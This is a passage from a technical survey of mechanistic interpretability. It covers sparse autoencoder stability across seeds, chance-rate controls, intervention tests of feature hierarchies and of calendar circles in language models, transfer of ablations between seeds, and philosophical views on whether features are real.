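5. Compute the chance rate by putting a control through the same steps.

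| Level | Measure of agreement | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | Share of latents with a counterpart above the cutoff | The same share for dictionaries trained on covariance-matched noise |
| Subspace | Average share of squared length in common | max(p, q) / d, or the score for random groups of latents of the same size |
| Graph | Share of links that reappear, among links whose two ends both have counterparts | The same share after shuffling children among parents in one run |

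The restriction in the last row is necessary because unstable latents make any graph look unstable. If half the latents have counterparts and the two ends of a link match independently, only a quarter of the links could reappear. Beating the shuffle doesn't show that the links mean anything, because a method that assigns parents by similarity of direction will tend to reproduce its links whenever it reproduces its latents. At the latent level, a dictionary trained on a model with random weights is a useful second control.

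### Reading the pattern of results

| Same method, different seeds | Methods with different priors | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The structure is probably in the activations |
| Agree | Disagree | The prior may have produced it, or the second method may be unable to represent it |
| Latents disagree, subspaces agree | Subspaces agree | Report the subspace and leave its individual latents unnamed |
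| Latents disagree, a broader result agrees | The broader result agrees | Report the broader result |
| No agreement above chance | No agreement above chance | These runs don't support the claim |

The second row needs the most care because different encoders miss different kinds of structure. A TopK SAE may miss a cluster that SpaDE finds simply because the cluster differs from its neighbours in distance and not in angle. To check, a researcher can plant the same structure in synthetic data and see whether the method that missed it recovers it there. If it does, its failure on the real model counts against the claim that the model has this structure.

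The fourth row covers findings that don't depend on particular latents. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve equations from physics, found an average matched cosine of only about 0.35 between SAE seeds, but a broader measure of where causal effects are concentrated was stable across separately trained networks. This measure can support a claim about concentration, but a claim about what one latent represents would need that latent to reappear.

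Even the result in the first row doesn't show where the structure came from or whether the model uses it. Different methods may agree because they all processed the same text, so the control with random weights is still necessary. Two matched latents can also affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many have the same effect on the output.

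## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A structure can be present in the activations, and reappear in every dictionary, without the model using it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, but does about as well as guessing on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. To find out whether a model uses a structure, researchers have to change the structure and check whether the output changes as predicted.

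### What an intervention has to show

Suppose a dictionary places "animal" above "bird" and "fish". If the model uses that hierarchy, three things should happen:

1. Changing the parent affects all its children. Removing "animal" from a bird token or a fish token should weaken whatever the model infers from something being an animal.
2. Changing one child leaves its siblings alone. Strengthening "bird" should favour bird words without changing how the model handles fish.
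3. A random direction of the same length, added at the same layer and token, does neither.

The second prediction concerns logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so siblings always affect each other's probabilities. If three words have equal logits, each has a probability of 0.33. Raising one logit by 1 lowers the probabilities of the other two words to 0.21 each, although their logits haven't changed.

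A latent can easily have a larger effect than a random direction, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any direction the model uses. Random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations are a stricter control, and a latent from an unrelated family, scaled to the same length, is stricter still.

A real hierarchy can fail these tests because of the dictionary. In the earlier animal and bird example, suppose the later layers read "animal" along w₁ and "bird" along w₂. A bird token has the activation w₁ + w₂, and removing one latent leaves the following:

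| Latent removed | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | w₂, a bird that is no longer an animal | w₁ + w₂, because the latent was already off |
| Child | w₁, an animal that is no longer a bird | 0, neither |

The model uses both features, but a researcher with the absorbed dictionary would conclude that the parent does nothing on bird tokens.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) comes close to testing the first two predictions. It compares how parents and children change a model's logits on 20 prompts, and reports that a parent's effect covers its children's effects while the children's effects overlap little. The first result could follow from arithmetic alone. For small edits, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the added direction, so a parent whose direction is close to the average of its children's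 directions has roughly the average of their effects. The same would be true of a "parent" made by averaging the directions for unrelated features such as "bird", "tax" and "French", so a parent like this would be a good control.

Adding a direction tests whether later layers can respond to it, while removing it tests whether the model was relying on it. When Zhang and colleagues removed a family's parent direction, the preference for the parent category fell by only 0.0086, about a sixth as much as it rose when they added the direction.

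### Circles for days and months

Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock, often represent numbers on a circle. Engels and colleagues looked for similar circles in language models. They grouped an SAE's decoder directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and gave higher scores to groups whose reconstructions were harder to split into independent or mutually exclusive parts. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

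They then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so only the other two models could show whether the circles matter. The intervention changed the activation at the token for the starting day:

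1. Reduce the activations to their five main directions of variation, and fit a linear probe that sends day number α to the angle 2πα/7 on a circle.
2. Replace the current day's point on the circle with another day's point.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that the model can't recover the original day from it.
4. Measure how far the logits shift from the original answer to the new one.

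In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about that other day. When the researchers moved the point around a grid inside and outside the circle, the model's answer followed the angle. The plane from the SAE group also worked, even though the SAE was trained without day labels. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it shifted the logits by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. The SAE plane still worked at layer 6, with a shift of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had practically no effect there.

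This is strong evidence that the model uses that plane to determine the day, but weaker evidence for the circular order. Once centred, the averages for the seven days span at most six dimensions, so a probe with five useful dimensions could come close to fitting a circle with the days in almost any order. The main comparisons did not include a random plane or a probe for a shuffled week. The shuffled probe would test the order directly. The circles in the SAE groups partly make up for this because they appeared before anyone fitted a probe.

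A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), narrowed what the circle does by studying how Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August. If the model rotated a point around the calendar circle, the circle should be present where the model combines the starting month with the number of months to add. The researchers located that step by finding small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. The model combined the inputs at the last token in layer 18, but a circle for the answer didn't reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

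When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14 or 114. In more than 60% of such swaps, the model gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. So to find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Switching off 28 neurons at layer 18 cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

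The original intervention result still holds, since moving a month's point on the circle changes which month enters the sum. But this doesn't show that the model computes by rotation. The two groups studied different models, and Feucht and colleagues don't assume that theirs is typical.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between two days of the week mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a day moves the activation towards the previous day and "very late" moves it towards the next, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

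They then had Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, and a step of the same length in a random direction had a similarly small effect. A step of that length along the direction that separates early from late times, which lies outside the circle's plane, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but it doesn't use the position between two days to determine it.

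Moving an activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 changed the output slowly near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. The smooth transition from Wednesday to Thursday that Bhalla and colleagues saw at layer 19 may therefore be partly due to the layer they chose. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so continuous properties such as colour or temperature could behave differently. The circular arrangement may come from word statistics, as in the co-occurrence account of hierarchies.

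### Whether an ablation carries over to another seed

The circle experiments changed a whole plane, but a claim about a single latent can also be tested by checking whether its counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed has the same effect on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li tested this on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and paired each latent with its match in the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

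For each pair, Li removed the first latent's contribution and recorded the change in the encoder's output, δ₁. Removing the matched latent instead gave a second change, δ₂. The ablation carries over if

Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25

which allows the two changes to differ by up to half the size of the first. The last column counts only pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both their encoder and their decoder directions.

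| Setting | Latents | L0 | All pairs that pass | Close pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 89% |

No pair below the 0.7 cutoff passed, but many pairs above it failed. Li's formula for the same error at the edited layer explains why:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how well the two latents' activation levels agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their sizes. Even if the levels agree perfectly and r takes its best value, the error is still 1 − c². This error is 0.51 at a cosine of 0.7 and falls to 0.25 only at a cosine of about 0.87. The usual cutoff for calling latents "shared" therefore admits pairs that differ too much even before the later layers process them.

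This layer error predicted the result for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting, so it can screen matches with little compute, but it can't fully replace measuring the output error. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the two errors disagreed in the same way on fresh images.

The low pass rate at layer 6 has no single clear cause. Only 50 of the 640 latents sampled at that layer passed with all four other SAEs. The layer 6 SAEs were very dense, with an average of 552 latents active per token. Splitting explains little of the low pass rate, because replacing the match with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345.

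The controls almost never passed. No latent passed when matched to an SAE with random decoder directions, and no pair passed after Li shuffled the matches. The random-direction result was nearly certain in advance, because among thousands of random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given latent has a cosine of about 0.13, so the layer error can't fall much below 0.98. Li also matched trained SAEs to SAEs trained on covariance-matched noise, and at most one pair in 2,560 passed. Comparing two noise-trained SAEs would be more informative, because it would measure how often the method alone makes ablations agree.

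### Why success does not single out one dictionary

Ablation results, like latents, can agree across seeds because all the runs share a prior. A more general difficulty is that the model never receives the dictionary's codes. An intervention replaces the activation x with x + v, and the later layers respond to v regardless of how the researcher chose it.

In the example from the beginning, adding (−1, 1) turns a singular noun into a plural one. With the axes as the dictionary, this switches "singular noun" off and "plural noun" on, while with the rotated dictionary it raises "grammatical number" from −0.71 to 0.71. The edit is the same in both cases, so if the model's grammar changes correctly, the result supports both dictionaries equally.

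Removing one latent does have different effects in the two dictionaries. Removing "singular noun" from (1, 0) leaves (0, 0), while setting "grammatical number" to zero leaves (0.5, 0.5). But if the model treats (0, 0) as no noun and (0.5, 0.5) as a noun of uncertain number, both labels predict the result correctly, and both dictionaries pass this test too.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that explanations the available evidence can't distinguish form an equivalence class. They argue that if changing an activation makes a model refuse more requests, this shows that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism. New kinds of intervention can rule out some of the explanations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports an experiment with small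 image networks in which the intended explanation mispredicted 52% of interventions on up to two variables, a failure that observation alone could not reveal. The procedure stops when all the remaining explanations make the same predictions for every intervention up to a chosen size, so more than one may remain.

Testing whether a network implements an entire algorithm also requires choosing which maps to allow from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines causal abstraction using such a map, under which interventions on the network must correspond to interventions on the algorithm. A sufficiently flexible map could do part of the computation itself, so restrictions on the map act much like a dictionary's prior.

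### Defining features without a training method

Two groups have tried to define what a dictionary should recover before choosing how to recover it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every representation is exactly Az, where A has M directions and z has at most K positive entries. It also assumes that no small set of directions nearly cancels out, and that every combination of K features occurs at varied strengths.

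The paper proves from these assumptions that no other exact dictionary of the same size is as sparse. No exact dictionary of that size can use fewer than K active latents per input, and an exact dictionary with fewer than M latents would need at least 2K on some input. The paper calls the features of this sparsest dictionary of its size atomic.

Here, whether a feature is atomic depends on how economical the description is, not on the model's later computation. For singular and plural nouns, the atomic features are "singular noun" and "plural noun", with M = 2 and K = 1, even if the later layers use only grammatical number.

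Hierarchies break the assumption about combinations, because a bird never occurs without an animal. For simple families, Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary still recovers when each feature is active. It doesn't necessarily recover the directions, because for any λ ≥ 0

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, but the angle between parent and child differs. So even if atomic features exist, the activations alone may not determine whether a child's direction is orthogonal to its parent's.

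The theory also predicts that dictionaries will recover the most common atomic features first and that larger dictionaries will keep them. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26–59% of their latents, while principal components shared at most 15%.

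They also predicted that a general latent lost to splitting would return in a large enough dictionary, and a latent for the prefix "a" did. But the larger SAEs also had a higher k. The dip disappeared when the smaller ones had the same k, so sparsity may explain the dip better than dictionary size does.

The persistence of common latents is the best evidence so far that some features don't depend on a particular dictionary. It also fits the instability across seeds described earlier, if that instability mostly affects rare latents. However, all the SAEs shared the same sparsity prior, and principal components aren't a null control for it because they lack one. SAEs trained on covariance-matched noise would be a better comparison. The results also may not carry over from whole-text embeddings to the middle layers of a language model.

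In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) look for numbers that don't depend on the dictionary's coordinates, instead of looking for unique directions. They treat each layer as a step in time and track a set of quantities computed from the activation, such as the activation levels of latents. If the values after a layer are always weighted sums of the values before it, plus input from other tokens, then a matrix T describes the step. Changing the coordinates by an invertible matrix R turns T into RTR⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are therefore unaffected by the rotations that make a dictionary's directions ambiguous.

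Dhor and Chen prove that the error in estimating the eigenvalues shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and they observe this rate in Qwen3-8B-Base. But they assume that the chosen quantities are closed under the step, so that no layer produces a value outside their weighted sums. The ordinary SAE loss doesn't enforce this closure. Without closure, T is only a best fit, and its eigenvalues can change with the quantities chosen.

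The eigenvalues also have no labels. On the task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the corresponding directions predicted the effects of ablations better than random directions but worse than principal components. The method also classified two networks with the same architecture but different seeds as distinct. Dhor and Chen conclude that the objects researchers can identify uniquely are different from the ones people can interpret.

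### What kind of thing a found structure is

Some researchers regard features as real parts of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. Their best argument is that a network that succeeds on inputs it has never seen must have learned regularities, so an explanation of what is inside it can be right or wrong. In the calendar questions, for example, rotation and decimal addition both give "February", but interventions showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses addition.

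That supports realism about computations more than realism about latents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's. By this standard, two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations are equally faithful. Realism about latents would lose support if dictionaries with suitable sparsity kept disagreeing as they grew, and if ablations rarely carried over between them. Li's 12% at one layer of DINOv2 is evidence against realism about latents, but the 70% persistence in text embeddings is evidence for it.

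*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the search for one true decomposition. Biologists explain the same animal through organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the real one. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if you expect a single correct dictionary size, and researchers should judge a dictionary by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention for the purpose at hand. The best evidence against this view would be one dictionary that outperformed the rest for every purpose, including purposes nobody had in mind when training it.

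Researchers also have to show that a dictionary is useful under the conditions in which people will rely on it. Joshi and colleagues point out that success on a proxy may not generalise, so a latent that detects deception in test prompts could still miss it elsewhere. Even if several levels of description are acceptable, some descriptions are still wrong. For example, a dictionary with feature absorption that treats "bird" and "animal" as mutually exclusive misdescribes how the features occur, even if it is useful.

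A third view is that every method is theory-laden, meaning that its assumptions shape what it can observe. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) describes a stronger, related view called structural idealism, which holds that structures are constructs people impose on experience to organise and predict it. Culcu placed three of five machine learning papers in that category, but one person's judgement of five papers is weak evidence about the field.

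The best argument for the theory-laden view is that every encoder needs some rule for switching latents on, and the rule affects how the encoder divides the data. TopK cut the circle of weekdays into sectors, while an L1 penalty cut it straight across. Joshi and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart, so what researchers can discover depends on the tools they have.

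In the same example, the filings already differed before anyone used a magnet, which limits the view. A method's assumptions determine which differences it can detect, but they needn't determine the result. The strong version of the view, that the method supplies all the structure, is hard to reconcile with results that go against a method's prior, such as the coherent hierarchy that a plain TopK SAE found in CLIP. Its defenders can reply that even this SAE assumed sparse codes and a linear decoder. Finding the same hierarchy with a method that assumes neither would answer that objection.
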